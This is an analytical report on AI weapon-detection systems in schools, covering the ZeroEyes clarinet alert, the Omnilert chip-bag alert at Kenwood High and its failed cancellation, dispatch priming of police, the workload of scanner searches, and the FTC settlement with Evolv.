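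The rule also shows how the rarity of guns can mislead verifiers. Suppose one alert in 200 shows a real gun, so the odds before anyone looks are 1 to 199. If a miss and a false escalation were equally bad, the picture would have to raise those odds 199-fold to justify escalating. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the picture only has to about double them. A verifier who has come to expect harmless objects may apply the stricter standard without noticing, and cancel alerts with doubtful pictures that the school would have wanted to treat as real.

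The harm from a miss is only what escalating would have prevented, which may be much less than the harm of the whole attack. An alert that comes as the first shot is fired may prevent little, since people nearby will call the police anyway. An alert two minutes earlier, for a rifle in the parking lot, could prevent nearly everything. The harm from a false escalation also varies. It includes frightened children, lost lessons, and a small chance that armed officers hurt somebody, which grows if they arrive expecting a gunman.

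Checking a little longer is often the best choice. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a false escalation counts as a loss of 1 unit and a miss as a loss of 99. A further check takes a few seconds, and the delay adds a loss of 5 units if there is a gun. The check wrongly clears 2% of guns and leads the verifier to escalate 10% of harmless objects. The table gives the expected loss for each choice.

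| Chance of a gun | Cancel now | Check, then decide | Escalate now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 2% | 1.98 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 19.80 | 1.46 | 0.80 |

Checking first has the lowest expected loss when the chance of a gun is between about 0.1% and 12%. At 2%, escalating at once has about four times the expected loss of checking first, though a verifier who couldn't check should escalate, since 2% is above the threshold for escalating without a check. But the range is sensitive to the loss from delay. If that loss were 50 units rather than 5, perhaps because the person was walking into a crowded cafeteria, checking would be the best choice only between about 0.2% and 1.7%.

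A verifier can also escalate an alert while checking continues. The police set off immediately, and a second person looks at other cameras and calls them off if the object turns out to be harmless. There is no delay if the gun is real, and a false escalation does less damage as long as the correction reaches the officers in time.

The verifier can also tell police what kind of gun it seems to be. ZeroEyes says that its staff can calm a police response by telling officers that a weapon is an airsoft or BB gun. This could prevent a needless shooting, but verifiers need much stronger evidence to calm a response than to escalate one, because an officer who relaxes after a mistaken description may be facing a real gun. Many replicas are made to look like real guns, so a small image will seldom justify telling police that a gun is a replica.

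Escalating on weak evidence can therefore be a deliberate policy, and some schools follow it without any software. FOX 35's *5 Central Florida schools impacted by lockdowns, threats in 2 days* reports that Winter Springs High School locked down after a report of students with a weapon. The weapon appeared to be a green toy water gun. Spokespeople for the Seminole County school district and the police said the school locked down "out of an abundance of caution". The same district runs the middle school where the clarinet set off an alert.

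### The clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School

On December 9, 2025, a boy at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, wore camouflage and a tactical vest, apparently for a themed dress-up day. He carried a clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to the police report quoted in WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025). ZeroEyes' software flagged him. Reason's *Brickbat* (2025) reports that human reviewers confirmed the potential threat and alerted the police. The school went into a "Code Red" lockdown.

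Someone then checked the school's cameras again, and dispatchers told the officers who were on their way that the suspected weapon was probably an instrument. The school's footage was therefore good enough to correct the mistake, but it is unclear whether ZeroEyes' reviewers had the same footage when they confirmed the alert.

The district's first account left out the student's costume, which made the alert look sillier than it was. WKMG News 6's *Student holding instrument like a gun prompts automated system* (2025), published the same day, gave the district's description of a student holding a clarinet like a rifle. The principal's message to families also left out the costume, which became public nine days later when the station obtained the police report. Kylee Ciullo, a parent, thought ZeroEyes had done its job and complained that because of the omission people were joking that a tuba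 would shut the school down.

The costume makes the reviewers' decision easier to understand, but it was weaker evidence than it looked. A reviewer might count the camouflage, the vest and the rifle-like pose as three separate signs of an attacker. All three had the same innocent explanation, because it was a dress-up day and a boy had come as a soldier and was playing the part. Someone at the school could easily have explained this, but a reviewer in another state had no reason to know it unless the school had told the company about the event or the reviewer called to ask.

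ZeroEyes did not accept that it had made a mistake. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo told reporters that the company would rather raise a false alert than miss a real threat, according to VOLT's *AI Weapon Detection Mistakes* (2025). VOLT sells a competing system, so it has an interest in making ZeroEyes look bad, but the position it attributes to Alaimo is reasonable. The superintendent also said the system had worked as intended. If the reviewers thought there was even a 5% chance of a rifle, and the district considers a miss 99 times as bad as a lockdown, they were right to escalate.

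Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, concludes instead that the human check "apparently failed". The lockdown alone doesn't show whether it did, because it would have happened whether the reviewers were sure they saw a rifle or just couldn't rule one out. If they were sure, they misread the picture, and better images or training might help. If they had doubts and escalated anyway, the remedy would be a different threshold for escalating or a quick call to the school. ZeroEyes could distinguish the two cases by having reviewers record their confidence before anyone knows the outcome.

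Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, whom VOLT quotes, thinks the arrangement pushes reviewers towards confirming a weapon. He says a reviewer who is told by a computer that there is a gun, and knows that seconds matter, will "err on the side of saying it's a weapon". Alaimo doesn't really answer this objection, since he says the company prefers to err in that direction. They disagree about how much harm false alarms do. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network, also in VOLT's article, points to the danger of sending armed police into a school to look for a shooter. Marlow adds the trauma of lockdowns and more contact between students and police. If those harms are serious, the threshold for confirming a weapon should be higher.

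VOLT responds to this problem by giving reviewers more context, including the student's movements across several cameras. This would probably have helped at Lawton Chiles, where a longer look revealed the instrument. VOLT also says its system at Prescott High School in Arizona can distinguish real threats from the wooden rifles used by the school's military training corps. This is a marketing claim, and a system that had learned not to flag wooden rifles could also miss a real one in the same hallway.

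ZeroEyes' defence is that it would rather be wrong than miss a gun, which means sending alerts about objects that are probably harmless. That is sensible if the people receiving the alerts know this, but ZeroEyes tells schools to trust its alerts as real threats. An officer who did so would expect a rifle when approaching a boy in a costume. If the alert instead read "possible rifle, may be an instrument, still checking", the police could set off just as quickly and arrive more carefully.

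The company also has different incentives from the school. Missing a gun could ruin its reputation, while a false escalation mostly harms students and the police. It may therefore set a lower threshold for escalating alerts than parents would. Seminole County pays ZeroEyes $250,000 a year. When reporters asked how many threats the system had stopped, the county's safety and security division called it an effective deterrent but gave no number, so parents can't judge whether the protection is worth the lockdowns.

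## Passing on the decision, and what went wrong at Kenwood High School

At Lawton Chiles, the correction reached the officers while they were still on their way. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, staff caught the mistake before anyone had called the police, but the officers never heard about it. On October 20, 2025, the district's safety office, which was responsible for reviewing the image, correctly cancelled an alert about a student with a bag of chips. Eleven minutes later, the principal reported the same alert to a police officer, and soon afterwards police were pointing guns at students.

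Most of the school evidence on this step comes from this one incident. The other studies described here tested police officers in a simulator or looked at emergency dispatch, so they show how officers use the information they receive, but not how well schools pass it on.

### From the alert to the search

The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools, except 7:21, which comes from the students' lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

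| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 | Omnilert's alert reaches the district for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | The district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager and a schools liaison from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
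| 7:21 | Dispatchers send officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

Omnilert's staff had already looked at the image and passed it on. According to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, they also sent a short video and the camera's location. The district's reviewers therefore had more than one frame, and the students say the reviewers recognised a bag of chips. But the alert also went to people who had no part in the review, including Kenwood's principal, Kate Smith.

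In the students' account, which Simpson summarises, at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. The officers ordered all four to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* instead reports that police detained all four but searched only one, and that the district cancelled the alert after the search. CBS is probably wrong about the timing, since the district and Omnilert both say that staff cancelled the alert within minutes. PC Gamer's *Multiple police cars showed up to a school* reports that officers noticed the chip bag in a bin about three minutes after they detained the students.

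People described the threat with more certainty as they passed the report on to the police. Smith told families that administrators had received an alert about someone who may have had a weapon, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. But the officers were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, reports that Smith wrote to the school resource officer that the object "might not" be a weapon. If that second-hand account is right, someone left out her doubt before the report reached the officers.

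This route would also have delayed the police if the gun had been real. They arrived 19 minutes after the alert. If the district's reviewers had seen a gun and called the police at 7:06, and the police had responded as quickly as they did to the principal's report, the first officer would have arrived at about 7:12.

### What the Inspector General found

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints and published a report in November 2025. The Baltimore Banner reported that fifteen people had received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the county police. Smith opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. She told investigators that after watching the video, she tried to contact safety staff and spoke with police, who told her that officers had cleared the school grounds. She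 noticed the cancellation only after that.

The investigators thought that someone using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand in the video could overlook the cancellation text. That is plausible if Smith was watching the video at about 7:06, when the cancellation went out. But the students allege that she opened the alert more than ten minutes later. If so, the cancellation was already on her phone, and she probably opened the link in the first text without reading the second.

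It would also help to know when she tried to reach the safety staff. If she tried before 7:17, she tried the right office first and got no answer, so reminding her whom to call would not have helped. If she tried afterwards, she may not have known that she should call them first.

The district told investigators that principals and assistant principals had received in-person training before the system went live. The Inspector General could not verify this because the district supplied no attendance logs. UA.News reports that Smith had received no training, but the missing logs don't show that.

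The Inspector General also found that the software "did not show any bias". According to The Baltimore Banner, this is because the software looks only at a moving object and does not consider a person's race or gender. This is weak evidence on the question the family raised, because software can make more mistakes about one group than another without receiving anyone's race as an input, for example if its training pictures showed mostly light-skinned hands. Testing for bias would require comparing how often the software raises false alerts for Black and white students who hold the same objects in front of the same cameras. The Banner does not mention such a comparison.

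Lamont Davis, whose grandson Taki Allen was the student with the chips, still believes race played a part. He doubts that the technology works fairly for Black people, especially those with dark skin. He also asks whether the principal would have alerted anyone if Allen and his teammates had been white. That question is about a person's decision, so a finding about the software can't answer it.

The Public Justice Center (2025), a legal advocacy group in Maryland, also blames the adults' response more than the software. It points out that Black students make up 39% of Baltimore County's enrolment but receive 62% of its suspensions. Those figures make Davis's question reasonable, but they don't show why Smith reported this alert. The group asked for an independent investigation of the whole chain of decisions.

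The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts and that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The report also recommended that school executives and police train on the procedures twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations. It had already retrained administrators and its police partners in November and reminded school resource officers of the after-hours procedure. It also said the findings confirmed its own account, although it had earlier told investigators about training that they could not verify.

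### The Parkville alert

Police searched Parkville High School on November 7, eighteen days after the Kenwood incident and two days after a staff safety meeting, and found nothing. According to Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security in Baltimore County* (2025), staff moved students out of the way during the search, and the students then returned to their normal activities. Hoodline labels the article as AI-assisted, so some of these details may be wrong.

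The failure at Parkville may have been different from the one at Kenwood. If the safety office validated the alert, the staff either misread the picture or chose to escalate a doubtful one, and clearer messages between them would not have helped. If the safety office cancelled it, somebody had again bypassed the cancellation, just after the district had told staff not to. Outsiders can't tell which happened without the district's record of who validated or cancelled the alert.

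### What the students allege

The four students sued on November 17, 2026, in Baltimore County Circuit Court. According to IBTimes UK, the defendants are Omnilert, the county, its board of education, Smith, the executive director of school safety and several police officers. The students allege unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. They want damages and an order that stops the schools from using Omnilert until the district improves its training and procedures. No court has ruled on the allegations.

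In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says that the principal overrode the cancellation, and asks whether she had the authority to do so. The Inspector General, however, accepted that she hadn't noticed the cancellation. If Engel is right, the district needed a clear rule about who may reopen a cancelled alert. But if she hadn't noticed the cancellation, she would not have known that the rule applied, and the district needed to make the cancellation impossible for her to miss.

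The students also quote text messages that Smith and the school resource officer exchanged afterwards. He told her it was a bag of chips and added a laughing emoji, and she replied "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking". The students' lawyers present this as callous. If the messages are genuine, they may also show that Smith thought she had asked an officer to check on something, while the officers who arrived thought they were facing an armed person.

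According to the complaint, the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%. A principal or police officer could easily take that to mean a 90% chance of a gun. But fewer than 1% of the district's alerts required a call to the police, so either this alert was very unusual or the rating is not the probability that there is a gun. The safest course is to leave the number off the messages.

WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* presents the same figure as more than 99% false positives, although the figure only measures the share of alerts that needed no call to the police.

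The students allege that the responding officers had the picture of Allen but did not look at it before drawing their guns. Engel also asks why none of the ten people in the police department who received the alert told those officers about the chips. According to the complaint, one of the three people who cancelled the alert was a police sergeant, so at least one member of the department knew by 7:06 that there was no gun.

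Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it was sorry for what the students went through. It said that everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". It is reviewing the complaint and will respond in court. The school district and the police declined to comment. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka cips paketini silah sanınca, öğrenciler kuşatıldı* reported that Smith did not immediately answer a request for comment.

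In 2025 the police had said, according to The Baltimore Banner, that the officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". The students could accept that the officers had wrong information and still argue that the police should have checked it, because others in the department had the correction.

### Messages that don't invite the wrong response

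Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that when something very bad happens, "you have multiple failure points". At Kenwood, any one of several changes would probably have kept the police away or sent them with better information. The Inspector General proposed some. The others follow from what went wrong, and a district should test them in drills before relying on them.

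The district intends its alerts to principals only as information, but a picture of a student who seems to be holding a gun looks like a request to act. A principal who receives it and does nothing may feel negligent. The simplest remedy is for the district to tell no one else until the reviewers have decided. Smith would then have received nothing that evening, or only a note about a cancelled alert. The district would also stop sending nearly all of these early warnings, since few alerts require a call to the police.

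When the gun is real, waiting to tell the principal loses a minute or two that could have been used to move students away. A district that doesn't accept this delay could send an early message without the picture, such as: "Camera alert near the front entrance. School Safety is checking it. Keep students inside. Do not call the police about this alert unless you see a weapon yourself."

Fewer recipients would also mean fewer chances for somebody to miss a cancellation. Suppose the three reviewers were among the 15 people who received the Kenwood alert, leaving 12 bystanders who could have acted on it. Suppose also that each bystander has a one in 10,000 chance, for any false alert, of missing the cancellation and calling the police. Engel says the county has 12 false alerts a day. At that rate, 12 bystanders would cause a needless police response about once every 69 school days, and three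 would cause one about every 278 school days. The probability is invented, but needless responses rise roughly in proportion to the number of bystanders, whatever the probability is.

The extra recipients could also help, because a principal who looks at the same picture may notice if the reviewers wrongly cancel an alert for a real gun. Omnilert's rule that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled is therefore too strict. Someone who thinks the reviewers made a mistake needs a quick way to challenge them, provided they know about the cancellation and mention it to whoever they call.

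At Kenwood, the cancellation arrived as a separate text, while the first text still linked to the alarming video. Someone can open the first text, follow the link and never see the cancellation. Omnilert could prevent this by updating the linked page as soon as a reviewer cancels the alert. Anyone who opened the video at 7:16 would then see "Cancelled at 7:06 by School Safety" across the screen, and anyone already watching would see the notice appear over the video.

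The Inspector General's advice to use the app would achieve much the same thing, as long as the app shows the current status next to the picture. It would not help people who see the picture outside the app. The students say that Smith took a screenshot and sent it to the school resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. A screenshot does not update when the alert's status changes. Omnilert could print the time and the words "not verified, check current status" on every image, so that any copy includes the warning.

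The safety office could also ask the principal of the affected school to acknowledge the cancellation, and phone if the principal doesn't reply within two minutes. According to the complaint, Smith never acknowledged hers. Asking all 15 recipients to reply would create a lot of work for mostly harmless alerts, but asking one principal is manageable. On October 20, the office would have phoned Smith at about 7:08, nine minutes before she contacted the school resource officer.

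Even the district seemed unsure who had the authority to call the police. Its spokesperson, Gboyinde Onijala, first said that Smith had followed protocol by alerting the school resource officer. She later said that administrators should work directly with the central security office, according to The Baltimore Banner. A principal handling an alert on a Monday evening could make the same mistake she made while explaining the incident to reporters. Superintendent Myriam Rogers told CBS News that a human has to verify a threat before police can respond. The district meant the system to work that way, but nothing stopped a principal from reporting an unverified alert by another route.

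The district now tells administrators with concerns to contact the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. This is clearer, but it gives a principal two people to try, both of whom might be unavailable in the evening. One phone number that somebody always answers while cameras are monitoring the schools would be better. The district should also decide in advance what a principal does if nobody picks up. A reasonable rule would be to call the police after a minute and tell them that the alert came from a camera and that its current status is unknown.

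The time of day affected what happened after Smith's message. During school hours, a school resource officer in the building could have walked outside and looked at the boys, whom he might have recognised. Because it was after hours, he called the precinct, and the patrol officers who came probably didn't know the students. In response, the district has reminded school resource officers of the after-hours procedure. It could also require an officer who gets a report about a camera alert to call the safety office before calling the precinct, or at least at the same time. The students were waiting for a ride after football practice, which happens most evenings in the season, so schools can plan for this situation.

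WMAR-2 News, citing the Inspector General's findings, reports that the district loses control of the alert notifications once the police are involved. At Kenwood, ten people in the police department received the alert, but the students say the officers who responded had not seen the cancellation. Sending notifications to individual phones is unreliable because recipients may be off duty or busy, and the officers on patrol may not be on the list.

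The police dispatch centre is a better place to send the decision. If each alert had a number, a dispatcher who received a report about Kenwood could look up the alert and see that the safety office had cancelled it. If the office cancelled an alert after officers had set out, the dispatcher could tell them over the radio. The officers could still go to the school, but they would know they were checking a cancelled alert.

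Telling officers the status in words would also work better than sending them the picture. The officers had about two minutes between dispatch and arrival, and they presumably spent much of that time driving. Omnilert's own reviewers had already looked at the picture and concluded that it showed a gun, so an officer who glanced at it on the way might have become more certain that Allen was armed.

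### How much officers rely on what they hear

Paul Taylor (2020) measured the effect of a mistaken report in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*. He randomly gave 306 active law enforcement officers different versions of a call about a possible trespasser, then had them face the man in a firearms simulator. The officers carried laser guns and responded to a video on a large screen, according to Forensic Magazine's *Incorrect Dispatch Information Linked to Deadly Force*.

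In a study reported in Inlander's *Study: Cops with erroneous dispatch information more likely to shoot in error*, some officers heard that a man might have a gun, and others heard that he appeared to be holding a phone. When he pulled out a phone, 62% of the officers who had heard about a gun shot him, compared with 6% of those who had heard about a phone. Both groups saw him do the same thing, so the difference came from what they had heard beforehand.

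The difference is far too large to be chance. Even with only 50 officers in each group, the 56-point gap would be more than seven times its standard error, the usual measure of how much such a gap varies by chance. And because Taylor assigned the calls at random, only chance could have put the more nervous or less experienced officers in one group.

The 62% does not mean that officers sent to a school after a false alert would shoot most students with phones. The man in the simulator pulled out an object in front of the officer, whereas Allen and his friends put their hands up. Officers may also shoot more readily with laser guns than when a mistake could kill someone. No officer fired at Kenwood. But a student who doesn't understand why police are shouting at him might well reach for his phone, and the officers at Kenwood had heard the more dangerous kind of report. According to the complaint,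 one officer told the students, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem".

There is also some evidence from real calls about mental health and public assaults, in research by Gillooly (2021) cited by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024). Officers were about 42 percentage points more likely to code such a call as high priority at the scene if the dispatch centre had coded it that way. This figure alone is weaker evidence than Taylor's, because dispatchers and officers might agree simply when a call really is urgent. Gillooly suggests giving call takers more feedback and more specific definitions for incidents that depend on judgement. An unconfirmed camera alert could usefully have its own definition, since a call taker without that category may have to choose between a suspicious person and a person with a weapon.

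With such a category, the dispatcher could have told the Kenwood officers: "Camera alert, possible gun. School Safety checked it and cancelled it at 7:06. The principal is asking for someone to look." This would have been more accurate than reporting a person with a weapon. It would also have been safer than telling them the boy had no weapon, because the reviewers had seen a picture of one object and had not searched anybody.

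## Searching a student after a walk-through scanner alert

The people who reviewed the Kenwood alert had only images to judge whether a student was holding a gun. A guard at a walk-through scanner can search the student's bag, but has to stand within reach of the student, who may be armed, while other students wait to get to class.

Nearly all the evidence on these searches comes from schools, and it consists of news reports, district policies, a federal case against Evolv and the company's own advice. These sources show how staff search students and how searches fail, but none measures how often staff miss a weapon.

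### From the alert to the end of the search

The guard first looks at the box on the screen to see where to search. Older metal detectors give less help. Bryan DalPorto, who runs school security in Niagara Falls, New York, told Cera and Koppelman that they "just beep" (*Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*). A fund affiliated with the article's publisher held Evolv shares at the time.

The guard then has to stop the right student. That student is still walking, so the guard has a few seconds to match the picture on the screen to a person, perhaps by a coat or the colour of a backpack.

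If the box marks the backpack, the guard should take it and put it on a table out of the student's reach. If the box marks a pocket or waistband, the guard can't separate the student from the object, so the search becomes more dangerous and more intrusive. The West Bend School District in Wisconsin offers a private space for any further search and lets students ask for someone of the same gender to use the handheld detector. The Guam Department of Education trains staff to give verbal commands, escort students, do pat-downs, and search bags.

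The guard then searches and has to know when to stop. According to Undark, secondary screening with a traditional metal detector is supposed to confirm that the person has no weapons, which is a stricter aim than finding something that could have set off the scanner. A guard who finds a laptop can meet that aim by taking it out, looking at it, and sending the student and the bag through again. If the scanner alerts a second time, the guard keeps looking.

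A second scan also protects students from unnecessary searches. If it doesn't trigger an alert, the guard can let the student go without emptying every pocket. Clarence Okoh, a civil rights lawyer whom Undark interviewed, objects that alerts give officials a legal reason to search students even though the technology is so often wrong.

Finally, the guard records what caused the alert. North Penn Now's *North Penn votes ahead new weapon scanner policy* reports that the Evolv system at North Penn High School in Pennsylvania archives a picture of each flagged student with the suspicious area highlighted. Someone still has to write down what was there. Staff also need to agree on what counts as a false alert. North Penn's superintendent, Todd Bauer, worked at the scanners on four mornings and said he had not seen "one single false positive", because he thought the system was right to be concerned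 about every object. One morning the objects were canned goods for a food drive. These were false alerts, since nobody had a weapon. If a district recorded them as correct, it would hide most of the work its scanners create.

### How much staff time the searches take

Based on Baltimore City's figures, each school gets about 156 alerts each morning. If each search takes 20 seconds, a school needs 52 minutes of staff time a day. The 20 seconds is an assumption, and is probably just long enough to take out a laptop and send the student through again. Searching a full backpack could easily take a minute, which would triple the total.

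The table is based on a school of about 519 students, the average for the city's 27 high schools. The lower alert rates are those Prince William County's security director gave for the country and for his own district.

| Students flagged | Alerts each morning | Staff-minutes at 20 seconds | Staff-minutes at 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 156 | 52 | 156 |
| 15% | 78 | 26 | 78 |
| 8% | 41 | 14 | 41 |

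Suppose all students arrive within half an hour and two guards search those the scanner flags. If it flags 30% of students, or 156, the guards can just keep up at 20 seconds per search. At 60 seconds per search, they finish only 60 before the bell, and the remaining 96 take another 48 minutes. A school is unlikely to hold students that long every day, so the guards would have to search faster or let some students in unsearched.

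An average search time can also obscure how long the difficult bags take. If nine searches in ten take 20 seconds and the tenth takes three minutes, the average is 36 seconds and the morning's total is about 94 staff-minutes, half of it spent on a tenth of the students. When guards are behind, they are most tempted to cut short these long searches, in which they haven't yet found what caused the alert.

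Staff can cost far more than the scanners. The Granite School District in Utah pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for the security staff who run the machines, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. Over four years, the staff cost $1 million, more than three times as much as the lease.

Cera and Koppelman obtained records from Dorchester County, Maryland, showing 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans over seven months. Of those alerts, 123 were for weapons, including firearms and knives, or about one in every 272. If each search took 20 seconds, staff would spend about an hour and a half searching for each weapon they found. At 60 seconds a search, they would spend about four and a half hours. Some districts would consider that a good use of time, particularly if the weapon was a gun, but guards would see hundreds of laptops and bottles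 between one weapon and the next.

Some schools have students take out the objects that usually cause alerts. Blad (2026) reports in *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* that students in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, hold their Chromebooks above their heads as they walk through. North Penn has students remove water bottles and umbrellas. Columbia Public Schools in Missouri, which uses OPENGATE scanners, asks students to take Chromebooks out of their backpacks and recommends plastic water bottles. This saves time on searches, but staff have to watch the objects students take out.

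Evolv also suggests screening bags separately by X-ray. Its *Is It Working?* describes a high school in Spartanburg School District Five that X-rays bags while the students walk through the scanner. Guards then don't have to open bags full of metal objects, but someone has to read the X-ray images, which is a separate skill.

### Why searches fail

The easiest mistake is to stop searching at the first harmless object that seems to explain the alert. Suppose one student in 10,000 carries a weapon, and a particular laptop always sets off the scanner. An alert for a student carrying that laptop gives the guard no information about weapons, because it would have happened anyway. If the guard finds the laptop and stops, the chance that the student has a weapon is still about one in 10,000, the same as before the scan. Scanning the student again without the laptop lowers that chance to about one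 in 100,000 if there is no second alert and the scanner detects nine in ten weapons.

Even a determined search can miss a gun. In October 2026, police at Kalamazoo Central High School in Michigan searched a 16-year-old's backpack twice before they found a loaded gun, according to a police report described in WMUK's *KPS says Kalamazoo Central's weapon detectors did not detect firearm* (2026). A parent had warned the school that a student might have brought a gun. If officers with a specific warning needed more than one search, a guard who has 20 seconds and expects a water bottle could easily miss a gun too.

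It is unclear whether school staff had already missed the gun that morning. The student said it set off the detectors and that a search afterwards didn't find it. The district says that its video shows no alert and that nobody searched him for that reason. Video is better evidence than a student's account, but the district also has an interest in the answer. The guards needed to search more thoroughly if the student is right, but had no reason to search at all if the district is.

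Guards can also search the wrong student. Grace Jiao, a student representative at North Penn, told a district committee that some scans lagged behind the student carrying the object, and she thought it better to go slower than to flag the wrong people. Evolv warns that when two students walk through close together, staff may not know which of them caused the alert and may have to search both. Searching both doubles the work but is much safer than guessing, because if the guard picks the wrong student, finds a harmless object and records a false alert, the student who caused the alert is already in the building. If a search finds nothing to explain the alert, the guard should check the picture on the screen again.

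Guards may wave students through when the line gets long. Trump's list of common screening failures includes shortened procedures, alarms that staff resolve without enough inspection, and untrained substitutes. Repeated false alerts may also make guards search less carefully. Blad reports that Dallas school police blamed "human error" after a student carried a gun through metal detectors in April 2024 and later shot a classmate in the thigh. Cera and Koppelman report that an Evolv scanner flagged a weapon at a Pittsburgh school in November 2024, but the school failed to confiscate it. These brief accounts don't establish that a long line caused either failure.

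Telling guards to take as long as they need creates another danger. David Riedman, who founded the K-12 School Shooting Database, argues in IPVM's *Weapon Detectors Won't Stop Planned Attacks, Warns K-12 School Shooting Database Founder* (2023) that long lines at the entrance leave hundreds of students exposed to an attacker. A school could search flagged students at a table away from the main line, so that other students can keep moving, and promise that nobody will be marked late because of a search. Both would take some pressure off the guard, though the separate table needs space and more staff.

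### When there is a gun

Almost all alerts are false, so a guard who stops a student expects to find something harmless, such as a laptop. A student carrying a gun knows the alert is real and may panic before the guard recognises the danger.

In March 2023, a student in Denver shot and wounded two staff members during a routine weapons search, Education Week (2023) reports. No scanner alert prompted the search. Riedman says the student's security plan required a daily search and that the two administrators were untrained. He wants separate, trained staff who can immediately isolate a flagged student. Riedman sees no benefit in school weapons detectors, partly because most school shootings happen outside the building, but his advice is still useful to a school that has already bought them.

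Some schools have safely recovered loaded handguns after recent alerts. At Joppatowne High School in Maryland, a detection system alerted staff as students arrived, and a search began at once. The school resource officer detained a 15-year-old and recovered a loaded handgun, according to WMAR's *Weapons detection system leads to loaded gun seizure at Joppatowne High*. At Lilburn Middle School in Georgia, an Evolv scanner flagged a loaded handgun in a backpack. School police and administrators took it at the entrance, and FOX 5 Atlanta's *Student arrested with gun at Lilburn Middle School* reports that people already inside never knew. Police took part in both responses, so a school whose nearest officer is ten minutes away can't assume the same result.

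Written policies are often clearer about whom to notify than about what the searcher should do. Sarasota County Schools' *District Facility and Event Security Screening* requires the employee to inform the school resource officer or local police when a scanned person has an illegal item. The West Bend policy lets the district request an officer to observe the screening in case staff find something. An officer at the table could respond faster than one staff have to call, but would also be present for hundreds of searches of students with nothing illegal.

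The guard needs a plan for the first few seconds after finding a gun. If the gun is in a bag on the table, it would be reasonable to keep the student away from the bag, call for help with an agreed phrase, and leave the gun where it is until an officer arrives. A second staff member could stop the line and move the other students back. If the gun is on the student's body, the guard may be safer backing away than trying to take it. Schools should plan these responses with local police and rehearse them, because a guard who has searched thousands of harmless bags will otherwise have had no practice responding to a gun.

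Staff also have to decide whether to lock down the school. When North Penn received a tip in October 2025 that a student had a gun, a security officer found him and he went to the security office without resisting. The district's safety coordinator, Brandon Rhone, said a lockdown was unnecessary because they were looking for one person and already had him, but that they might have restricted movement in the building if they had been looking for a second person. By the same reasoning, once staff at a scanner have both the student and the gun, a lockdown mainly makes sense if someone else may be involved.

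### The federal case against Evolv

In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of deceiving customers about what its scanners could do. According to the complaint, Evolv claimed its Express scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The FTC alleged that in schools the scanners had missed weapons and flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. Gizmodo reports that, according to the court filing, scanners missed an off-duty police officer's gun but raised an alarm for a student's lunchbox.

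The best-known example was the Utica stabbing of October 2022, in which an Evolv scanner reportedly failed to detect a seven-inch knife. After officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false-alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to KSL's account of the complaint. That figure must be the share of students without weapons whom the scanner flagged, not the share of its alerts that were false.

Undark reports that the district later replaced the high school's scanners with traditional metal detectors. Trump adds that people disputed whether anyone had told the district that the system could detect knives. This matters because staff at the entrance may stop looking for knives themselves if they think the scanner will find them.

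*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the wider allegation that Evolv's scanners failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings, and that the false-positive rate rose as high as 50% at higher settings. On this account, schools had to choose between fast entry and better detection, although the complaint alleged that Evolv had marketed the scanners as providing both.

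The FTC also alleged that Evolv had helped design a test it advertised as fully independent, and had worked with the tester, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, to remove negative findings from the report. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* describes a longer version of the report that the company had not made public. In that version, the scanner detected 58% of knives. The test took place at a stadium, so the figure may not hold for schools, but a school choosing a scanner setting would have wanted to know it.

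The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. A magistrate judge signed the order on December 5, 2024. In the order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv neither admits nor denies the allegations. The order allows Evolv to make claims about detection accuracy, false alarms and labour costs if they are not misleading and the company has reliable evidence for them. NBC Chicago incorrectly lists these among the claims that Evolv can no longer make.

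The order also let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Its exclusions included schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days or had bought 15 or more scanners. Blad reports that five of the 65 districts Evolv notified asked to cancel. This suggests that most were content to continue, though cancelling would also have meant finding another way to screen students.

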